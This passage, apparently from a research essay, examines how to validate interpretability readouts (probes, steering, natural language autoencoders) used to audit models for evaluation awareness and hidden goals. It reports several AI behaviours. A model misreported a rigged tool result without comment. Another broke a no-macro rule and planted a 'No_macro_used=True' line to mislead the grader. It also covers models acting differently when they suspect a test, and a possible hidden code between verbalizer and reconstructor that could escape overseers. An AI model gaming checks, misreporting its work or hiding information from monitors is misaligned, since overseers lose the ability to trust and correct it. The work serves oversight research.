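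The same problem arises with a readout of how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can calibrate a probe for hidden goals on models in which they planted the goals themselves, but they have no models in which they know how strong a spontaneous suspicion is.

Physicists made progress anyway. According to Chang, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they began with crude ways of ordering things from hot to cold, then built instruments that agreed with this ordering but were more precise. The instruments allowed better tests of theory, which led to better instruments. Interpretability researchers can also proceed gradually, using checks that each rule out some of the ways a readout could be wrong.

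### Whether the activations contain the information

The weakest of these checks tests only whether a property can be decoded from the activations. High accuracy isn't enough to show this, because a flexible probe with plenty of training data can memorize the answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, argues that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the information in the activations.

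To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang train a second probe on a control task, which has random answers. If the real task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed. "Love" might count as a noun wherever it appears, and "table" as a verb. The activations contain no grammatical information about these labels, so the probe has to learn them by itself. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

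selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, so memorization could explain most of its success. If it scored 70% on the control task, its selectivity would be 27 points. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective at labeling parts of speech than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain those networks, often didn't improve their selectivity.

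*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as that baseline. In English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. A control task like this can reveal a probe that memorizes, but it may miss one that takes some other shortcut.

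Researchers can design controls for a shortcut if they know what it might be. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting each state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all the states at each position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't use position to tell those states apart.

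The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they must have picked up something besides position. Their average advantage was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor could adapt this control for a probe that detects whether a model suspects it is being tested by shuffling the labels among prompts that all look like exam questions. If the probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it might only be detecting exam questions.

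Even a highly selective probe may detect information that the model never uses. To rule that out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's output changes.

### Whether the model uses the information

Suppose someone claims that a model adds three numbers by first adding the first two and storing the result in a particular set of activations. A researcher can test this by running the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copying those activations from the second run into the first. If they hold the sum of the first two numbers, the copy replaces 3 with 9, and the model should answer 9 + 3 = 12. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

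The idea behind the test is causal abstraction. An explanation is a valid abstraction of a model if changing something in the explanation always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the model. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, write the error for one pair of changes as

error = D( E(Y | do(ν)), τ(M(Y | do(μ))) )

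E is the explanation and M is the model. The change ν replaces a value in the explanation, μ makes the corresponding change to the model's activations, and Y is the quantity compared afterwards. The mapping τ translates the model's numbers into the terms of the explanation, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In the example, E gives 12. If the model also gives 12, the error is zero. If it still gives 6, the copied activations had no effect on the answer.

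An explanation can score perfectly on interchange interventions and still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues point out that the usual test compares only the final outputs, so the explanation's intermediate steps may differ from the model's. For example, if a model adds three numbers, someone might claim that it converts the sum of the first two to binary before adding the third. Replacing that sum with the one from another input would produce the predicted answer every time, even if the model never used binary.

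An explanation can also leave out something important. If it includes only 200 of a model's internal units, it implies that the others make no difference to the behavior being explained. Méloux and colleagues think researchers should test this by changing the other units too and checking that the behavior stays the same.

To find out which validity measures work, the researchers built ten simulated systems with known correct explanations and made broken versions in which the explanation no longer fitted the system. They tried more than thirty measures, including probing accuracy. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, and only when they included tests of the parts that the explanation left out. The researchers' own measure includes those tests and averages the error above over many changes. It passed in every system and could reach a stable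 value after as few as 30 changes.

That result is a good reason to demand interventions, but it comes from systems for which the researchers had constructed τ by hand. In an audit, τ is in dispute, since it plays the same part as Chang's law f. Interventions help, because a wrong translation will often predict the wrong behavior, and people can observe behavior. But a sufficiently complicated translation may fit almost any model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent theoretical work suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the translation is simple and the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

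### Steering with an edited description

No one has a full causal explanation of how Claude suspects it is being tested or plans a rhyme, so no one can run all these tests on a natural language autoencoder's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions more loosely by editing them and steering the model with the difference. They said they aimed only to show that descriptions are causally related to behavior in roughly the way sparse autoencoder features sometimes are.

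Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time. When the push was half as long as the activation, no couplets ended in "rabbit", but fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house" because some of the writing was starting to break down. The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one that the NLA reconstructed from the edited description, which had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6's behavior. In an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

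The contrast suggests that the layer matters a lot. An auditor who steered Opus 4.6 only by replacement would have found nothing and might have concluded the description was wrong. An intervention can fail because the readout is false or because the researcher intervened in the wrong place.

The other edit, from "reward" to "penalty", moved answers from even numbers to odd ones more effectively than a random push. The researchers averaged the steering direction over five descriptions of one activation and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Every answer was still a number, so the steering hadn't simply broken the model. However, Claude's preference for even numbers was fragile to begin with. It changed with small details of the prompt and with the size of the promised reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

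These experiments show that the NLA can write something into an activation that the model treats as a penalty, but not that the NLA correctly read a reward there. A strong enough push toward "penalty" might discourage even answers whether or not the original activation represented a reward. The researchers chose a token where the descriptions strongly mentioned the reward. Making the same push at tokens where the descriptions don't mention it would help to tell the two possibilities apart, because the effect should be weaker there if the NLA's reading was correct.

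### What a random push can miss

Comparing a push along a chosen direction with a random push of the same size rules out the possibility that any push of that size would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that the researchers have described the direction correctly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) demonstrate this with labels for sparse autoencoder features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Researchers usually check a label by steering with that one feature at one typical strength. The pair varied the strength, steered with several features together, and compared the results with random directions.

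In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the texts that most activated one feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for sentences where a model explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model wrote a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. If the label was right, steering toward the feature should have preserved or strengthened the disclaimers. Instead, the model began to talk like a contemplative philosopher at medium strength, and the disclaimers disappeared at high strength. The philosopher's voice was fully coherent in only a minority of samples, but steering a feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B made that model switch cleanly to speaking as "we".

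Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label "AI self-disclaimer" correctly describes when the feature is active but not what it does across the range of strengths. An overseer who sees this label in a feature list may therefore misjudge how the model would behave if the feature were stronger, even after using the label to correctly interpret the text the model is processing.

The researchers also suppressed three features that each seemed to concern philosophical or wondering language. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact, but suppressing all three reduced these texts to sentences with placeholders instead of content. A strict detector found the placeholders in 7 of 72 samples, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount. None of the three features' labels suggested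 that suppressing them together would have this effect.

Random directions also did damage in these tests, reducing the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The standard automatic checks for broken text, which look for repetition and unusual length, missed some cases where variety had fallen to a third of normal. A researcher who relied on these checks could mistake damage for a meaningful change in behavior.

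These were small models, and the researchers had picked features connected with one unusual habit of speech. When they screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features under a preregistered plan, they found no other coherent switch, because the text had already deteriorated at the strengths where the style changed. The results show that one successful steering run is weak support for a label, but not how often labels fail. Likewise, passing a test at one token is weak support for an NLA description.

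### Agreement between different methods

A single tool may have a fault that none of its own tests can reveal. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault wanted to choose between thermometers without assuming any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which Chang calls comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings varied with the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and mercury in another read 354. Two air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air.

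His test assumed little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. The NYU notes point out that it might not have singled out one type of thermometer. Several types could each have been consistent with themselves while disagreeing with the others. Researchers could apply the same test to verbalizers by training several on the same model and comparing their descriptions. Differences would be a warning sign, though matching descriptions could still all be wrong for the same reason.

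Something similar happened when Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's notes on a later part of the book, Chang thinks that each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. The general reason for caution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that inaccurate measurements may share a bias that averaging doesn't cancel out.

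Independence can make a large difference. One alarm from the earlier probe with a 5% false alarm rate raises the chance of a hidden goal from 1% to 15.4%. If a second probe with the same error rates also sets off an alarm, the chance rises to 76.6% if the two make mistakes independently, but stays at 15.4% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared an NLA with another interpretability method when they investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer.

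The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 when Claude wrote its answer. This agreement is some evidence because an attribution graph doesn't involve a language model that writes plausible prose. But the graph supports only the explanation of where 491 came from. The NLA's output also mentioned deception at the token where Claude misreported the result, but not before. The researchers took this to mean that Claude noticed the discrepancy without having planned to deceive, and the graph doesn't test that interpretation.

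Across many descriptions, NLA claims generally agreed strongly with sparse autoencoder features. This agreement is hard to measure precisely because an NLA's claims are often more specific than a feature's label. A feature for royalty, for example, might be consistent with a description that names the wrong king. Both tools can also miss the relevant state if they read activations from the same layer and that state is at another.

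### Finding the cause outside the model

A readout has stronger support when it agrees with evidence other than readouts. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was, say, Russian.

In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka, which might have explained why Claude answered in Russian. But the descriptions of activations before that word already mentioned Russian, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five conversations, in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each, the descriptions persistently mentioned the right language well before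 Claude wrote in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't just naming languages at random.

The suspicion appeared so early, and on such thin evidence, that the researchers guessed that the training data was flawed. Some examples might have prompts translated into English but answers still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for subtle signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

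This partly avoids the problem of nomic measurement. The researchers didn't need to know what the model represented, because the readout led them to expect faulty documents, and anyone with access could read those documents. The readout may still have been a lucky guess, since someone who saw only the conversations might have suspected the same fault. Finding the faulty documents also doesn't confirm every sentence in the descriptions. A direct test of the cause would be to repair the data, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped.

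### Testing a measure that has no right answer to compare with

Psychologists often have to validate a test when they have nothing definite to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a method for this called construct validation. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that people can't observe directly but that a test is supposed to reflect. Researchers work out what else should be true if the test does measure the attribute, then check those predictions.

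In one example, students' scores on a test predict how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure a tendency to be anxious or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, scores should also correlate with how tense friends rate the students, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career goals. If researchers find the first two relationships but not the third, they have good reason to interpret the test as a measure of anxiety.

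Cronbach and Meehl call the system of expected relationships a nomological network. At least some of the relationships must involve things people can observe, and researchers must state them clearly enough for others to accept or reject. Someone who keeps getting negative results can't go on claiming that the test measures the construct.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues validated their measure of evaluation awareness in essentially this way. For each conversation, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from Claude's replies. A language model then graded the resulting descriptions, and the conversation counted as aware if at least one referred to a test. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only mentioned an exam-like format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format", but count references to tests such as GPQA, a well-known set of science questions for testing AI models. Two of the researchers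 graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

They couldn't observe whether Claude really suspected a test, but they could do three things that ought to make it more or less suspicious.

| What the researchers did | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared 16 evaluations with real use | Higher in evaluations | Above 5% in 10 of the 16, compared with 4% in internal coding sessions |
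| Steered Claude toward or away from its internal pattern for being tested | Up or down to match | Moved as expected in all six evaluations tried |
| Rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower in all 11, though several differences were within noise |

In 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Its written awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenario. On this measure, the NLA regularly detected something an overseer reading the transcript would have missed.

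The 5% line is uncertain because it comes from only 2 flagged conversations out of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary use, though a rate of 40% would be easy to tell apart.

The NLA might only be detecting text that looks like a benchmark, which would explain why measured awareness was lower in real use. The rewriting results fit this explanation too, since a multiple-choice question looks less like a benchmark when rewritten as a casual message. For the alignment tests, however, one control group is evidence against it. That group consisted of real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or manipulative, which can resemble those tests on the surface, and measured awareness was low there too.

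The results of steering are harder to explain by surface features of the text, because steering changes the activations but not the prompt. The researchers obtained the steering direction by comparing activations for a prompt that announced a test with those for a similar prompt that didn't. They then added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the descriptions might mention a test only because the researchers had put the idea directly into that layer's activations. But when they steered away from the pattern in three evaluations from an earlier audit, Claude also wrote about tests less often, so the steering had evidently changed more than the NLA's descriptions.

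The main strength of this kind of validation is that no single alternative easily explains all three results. But results can also be too clean. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a scale of attitudes toward the church should give churchgoers and others different scores, but if it separated them perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. Likewise, it would have been suspicious if the NLA had flagged every evaluation and no real conversation, because a model surely overlooks some tests and sometimes suspects one where there is none.

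In the blackmail scenario, the NLA unexpectedly flagged fewer conversations than Claude's own writing did. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a reply of several thousand can easily miss the sentence in which Claude voices its suspicion. But descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention awareness either, which random sampling can't explain. The researchers leave the relationship between the two measures to future work.

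### What the numbers mean

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating measured awareness as a "relative metric" for comparing evaluations or conditions. A result of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it is sure of a test in 20% of conversations. The result depends heavily on the arbitrary rule that one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a conversation. If each description had a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake, independently of the others, about 39% of conversations would be flagged even if Claude never suspected a test. With 10 descriptions per conversation, under 10% would be.

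Before thermometers, people used thermoscopes, which could show that one thing was hotter than another. The NLA measure is at about that stage. A company could reasonably use it to decide which of two test designs seems more realistic to a model, since the rule is the same for both. The company couldn't use the measure to say that a model behaved well while 90% confident that the test was real.

Such measures may not become more precise in the way that thermometers did. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, doubts that the gradual process Chang describes will work for questionnaires about well-being, partly because what should count as well-being depends on ethical considerations that vary with context. For evaluation awareness, the more obvious obstacle is that the term covers several states. Claude may recognize a benchmark by name, doubt that an email is genuine,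 or believe that nothing it does will affect a real person.

These differences affect what the evidence supports. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. An auditor faces a similar problem if she worries that Claude behaves well only when it thinks nobody can get hurt. She learns little about that belief from a description that names a coding benchmark, even though the grader counts it as awareness.

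### Letting other people check the evidence

All these checks involve choices that can change the result, and an overseer who sees only the conclusion can't tell how much they mattered. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. In some experiments, simply measuring a component's influence by the probability of the model's answer instead of the raw score behind it can change which components appear most important.

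One proposal is to make interpretability claims auditable, as results in some other fields are. Part of it is a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, criticisms and partial results that don't amount to a paper. Guidelines would develop from what proves useful there. Early examples include running a method on a random model or with scrambled labels to see whether it fails as it should, testing on a random selection of cases, and reporting the cases that went badly. The guidelines are not meant to become a checklist, because a study could satisfy every item and still be wrong.

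The other part is a system that records which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each conclusion depends on. For the finding about 10 of 16 evaluations, the record would include the grader and its instructions, the choice of 50 tokens, and the 50 coding sessions behind the 4% baseline. If someone later discovered that the grader misclassifies exam-style descriptions as awareness, the record would show which conclusions to recheck.

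Outsiders can't repeat an experiment from a record alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so anyone with enough computing power can test the method on those models. Repeating the tests on Claude requires its activations, which Anthropic's customers can't see.

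## Whether a readable description reports the model or the reader

A verbalizer's description can be true without coming from the model it describes. The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and it may be able to infer from an activation what text the target model was reading. If it writes that a conversation looks staged, the target may have represented that suspicion, or the verbalizer may have recovered enough of the conversation to draw the conclusion itself, and the description would read the same in both cases.

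### Two reporters that pass the same tests

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a general form of this problem. Its main example is an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state might represent the theft, but people watching the screen would still see a diamond. Its developers therefore train a reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

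The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those. A direct translator answers with the information the system has, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. The two agree whenever people are right but disagree when the camera has fooled them, which is the situation the developers wanted a reporter for.

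The difference matters a lot to an auditor. Suppose she is reading conversations that seem a little staged, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model recognized a given one as a test. A direct translator reports recognition in 90% of the conversations where it happened and 10% of those where it didn't, so a report of recognition should raise her estimate to 79%. A human simulator reports recognition in 60% of the conversations whether or not the model recognized the test, because that is how often a person would find them suspicious. Its report should leave her estimate at 30%. If she thinks she is equally likely to have either kind of reporter, a report of recognition should raise her estimate to 48%. Both reporters depend on the model's internal state, since the simulator also uses the activations, if only to find out what the conversation was about.

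It can be hard to tell whether a description reports the model's internal state or the reader's own inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a task from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the script, although the model had not written that this was its purpose. The descriptions may directly translate what was in the activations. But a language model that had recovered the macro and the line from the activations would suspect a trick, as would most people who saw the two together.

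*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the text a model has read, claims about what its hidden state contains, and claims about what it is doing, such as planning or intending something. Anyone with the transcript can check the claims about the text. Overseers mostly care about plans and intentions, but there is no record to check those claims against.

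### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers need the activations by comparing two verbalization methods with a model that was given only the original text. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it.

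The first method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), is an earlier method related to the activation oracle that trains a language model to answer questions about all of a text's activations at one layer. The second, Patchscopes, needs no training. It copies a single activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model continue. The questions were about simple facts related to something in the text, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same kind of model the text and the question in ordinary words.

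| Model used as both target and verbalizer | LIT | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These are shares of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question. Patchscopes did worst, even though the researchers gave it several tries by counting it as correct if the answer appeared after copying the activation into any of the model's layers. With Llama, LIT beat the baseline by 7 or 8 points on athletes' sports and positions but lost by 13 on where foods come from. So activations may help with some of these questions, but a good score on the whole test doesn't show that a verbalizer learned anything about the target from its activations.

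A verbalizer isn't given the text, so it would first have to recover it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations back into the words that produced them. They then gave the recovered words to an ordinary language model and asked it the same questions. When the recovery model had a whole layer's activations, the answers averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With a single activation, it recovered the text less accurately, but the answers still matched those of Patchscopes on about half of the question types.

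*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. LIT's scores in the experiment give no reason to think it does more than text inversion, though the experiment doesn't prove that LIT works that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests on which their NLAs improved during training. They therefore used the tests to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that NLAs provide information a reader of the transcript lacks.

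*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the inversion openly. The method first reconstructs the source text from an activation as well as possible, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. An overseer can compare the reconstruction with the real transcript and see where an answer came from, which makes mistakes much easier to catch.

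### Facts that only one model knows

When a verbalizer correctly gives the dollar as the currency of the United States, nobody can tell whether the answer came from the target's activations or the verbalizer's own training, because either could supply it. Li and colleagues therefore trained only the target on biographies and interviews of invented people, which gave each person's country and favorite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The verbalizer never received these documents, so it could get the facts only from the target's activations.

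There was still a way to cheat, which was to guess from the name. Somebody with a Korean name, for instance, is more likely than most to come from Korea. The researchers made three versions of the dataset to detect this. In one, the attributes fitted the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the last, both the names and the attributes were fantasy. A direct translator would do well on all three, while a guesser would do well only when the attributes fitted the names. The results for a person's country, with Llama as both models, were:

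| Version of the dataset | LIT | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes of the fantasy people. For the shuffled people, the verbalizer's answers agreed more with the original attributes, which fitted the names, than with the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

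The facts may not have been present in those activations in a form that any tool could read. This objection has some support. In a later version with more people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

The researchers also reversed the roles, which avoids the objection. They trained the verbalizer on facts about the fantasy people and used a target without that training. The target had nothing to report, so a verbalizer that only translated the target's internal state should have scored zero. LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and averaged 27%. When both models had been trained on the facts, it averaged 24%. Lucky guesses probably account for part of both figures, and the two tests may not have been matched closely enough for the small difference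 to be meaningful. But on average, the verbalizer seems to have named the attributes about as accurately whether or not the target had been trained on them.

A verbalizer that fills gaps with ordinary knowledge is poorly suited to audits. A company audits a new model because it may have learned something unusual, such as a hidden goal, and such a verbalizer will tend to describe an ordinary model.

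These experiments used small models and methods older than NLAs, and there is evidence on the other side. For instance, the activation oracle in the Taboo experiment sometimes named a secret word that wasn't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a similar setup to test verbalizers on models they weren't trained for. Three models made from the same base receive the same user message, and each hints at a different word. A verbalizer that only recovered the message could not tell the models apart, although it might guess a word from the hints in a model's own replies.

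### Whether models explain themselves best

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a reason not to use a verbalizer as different from the target as possible, even if a verbalizer's own knowledge gets in the way. They trained language models to answer questions about a target's internal workings, using other interpretability methods to establish the right answers, and tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it.

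In one task, the explainer had to predict what the target would answer if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. For example, copying activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy. In another task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict the target's answer without the hint. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

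| Task, with Qwen3 8B as the target | Qwen after training | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removing the hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Before it was trained to explain itself, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, though the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed in about half. A model needs training to use any advantage it has in explaining itself.

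The advantage may also have little to do with the explainer and target being the same model. In a third task, explainers described activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers measured how well someone could predict the target's activity from each description. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 on its own activations, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.49. Qwen scored 0.21. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.13 at first, and 0.34 after the researchers trained a converter to line up the target's activations with its own. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that an explainer's performance depends on how similar its activations are to the target's.

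*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) supports this interpretation. It uses one verbalizer for several target models, with a small trained adapter to convert each target's activations, and reports results competitive with strong methods in which each model explains its own activations. A separate model can evidently explain a target's activations if an adapter first converts them into a suitable format.

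These results don't contradict the ones about invented people. Li, Guo and colleagues trained their explainers on tens of thousands of correct answers about the target's internals, then asked about interventions, whose results general knowledge would not supply. But the results do create a dilemma, because a verbalizer copied from the target, like the one in an NLA, is in the best position to read the target's activations but also starts with the same knowledge as the target. A correct statement of fact from it is therefore weak evidence that it read the fact in the activation.

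### Looking for a private code

An NLA's descriptions could also mislead people if the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting descriptions and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. If part of the message were hidden in the word choice or the order of the points, a rewrite that kept the plain meaning would destroy that part and make the reconstruction much worse.

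Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each made the reconstruction only slightly worse. These losses didn't grow during training, whereas they probably would have if a code had been developing. Removing contradictions to make the text coherent made the reconstruction much worse, and so did cutting the text to two or three sentences. But both edits delete some of what the description says, so we would expect a loss even without a code.

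Denamganaï repeated the test on a publicly released NLA, using a language model that had played no part in the NLA's training to rewrite the descriptions. The loss from rewriting was 2.1% of the loss from giving the reconstructor a description of a completely different activation.

This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries the messages, but the messages could still be false. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned a white jacket whenever an activation had some property that is hard to name, and the reconstructor had learned what the jacket stood for. The jacket would survive paraphrasing, shuffling and translation into French. An overseer would take it for a harmless invented detail, like the jacket in the description of the rabbit couplet, and wouldn't know that it carried information. Nobody has shown that NLAs do this, but these tests wouldn't detect it if they did.

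### Reliable themes and unreliable details

Descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, and training doesn't reduce it, so an overseer needs some way to decide which parts to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had another language model compare each checkable claim with the text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly described the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also falsely claimed that the text mentioned a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the text's subject.

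Themes are safer partly because they rule out less. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim c is by

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations that the claim is true of. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation and provides 0 bits. If one activation in eight came from a text about history, "this is a history text" would provide 3 bits, and a claim naming a king who figures in one in 4,096 would provide 12. An overseer who follows the advice to read for themes will make fewer mistakes, but she gives up most of what made a verbalizer more attractive than a short list of labels.

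The researchers also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule, but the descriptions aren't independent. The same verbalizer wrote all of them, from activations that had nearly the same text behind them, so it may repeat a natural mistake as readily as a fact. If the text about Joseon records leads it to name one famous source, it could well name that source at all ten tokens.

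The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check claims, by deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. For individual claims, the results were too noisy to rely on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives another reason for caution with such tests, which is that an edit that changes more than the tested claim can make the claim appear several times better grounded in the activation than it is.

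All this evidence concerns claims about the input, because the researchers could check only those. An overseer has to hope that the same rules apply to claims about what the model is thinking, since a verbalizer can be good at recognizing Korean history in the input and bad at recognizing the model's intentions, or the reverse.

### Why fluent English can mislead

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pick out an activation without explaining what the activation does. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If someone then replaced the part about bad news with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score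 would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation, not because the claim was false.

They read the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims close to the subject of the text helped the reconstructor more than distant ones, whereas a reconstructor sensitive to truth should have treated all false claims alike. This is the pattern one would expect if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim was to the subject. True claims would then help most simply because they tend to be the closest.

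A defender of NLAs could answer that the target represents related things in similar ways, so a description that comes close to the right activation is usually about the right subject. They could add that changing "reward" to "penalty" did change Claude's behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words point to a real state, but they think steering was needed to find out whether that state plays the role the words suggest.

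Denamganaï tested how well the wording distinguishes true descriptions from false ones, using the NLA's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer. The reconstructor was given an activation and several candidate descriptions to rank. When the false candidates described activations from other conversations, it ranked the true description higher in all 320 comparisons. When the false candidate was a fluent copy of the true description with one claim changed, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. With a small sample (n = 35) and a standard error of 6.7 points, that figure is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

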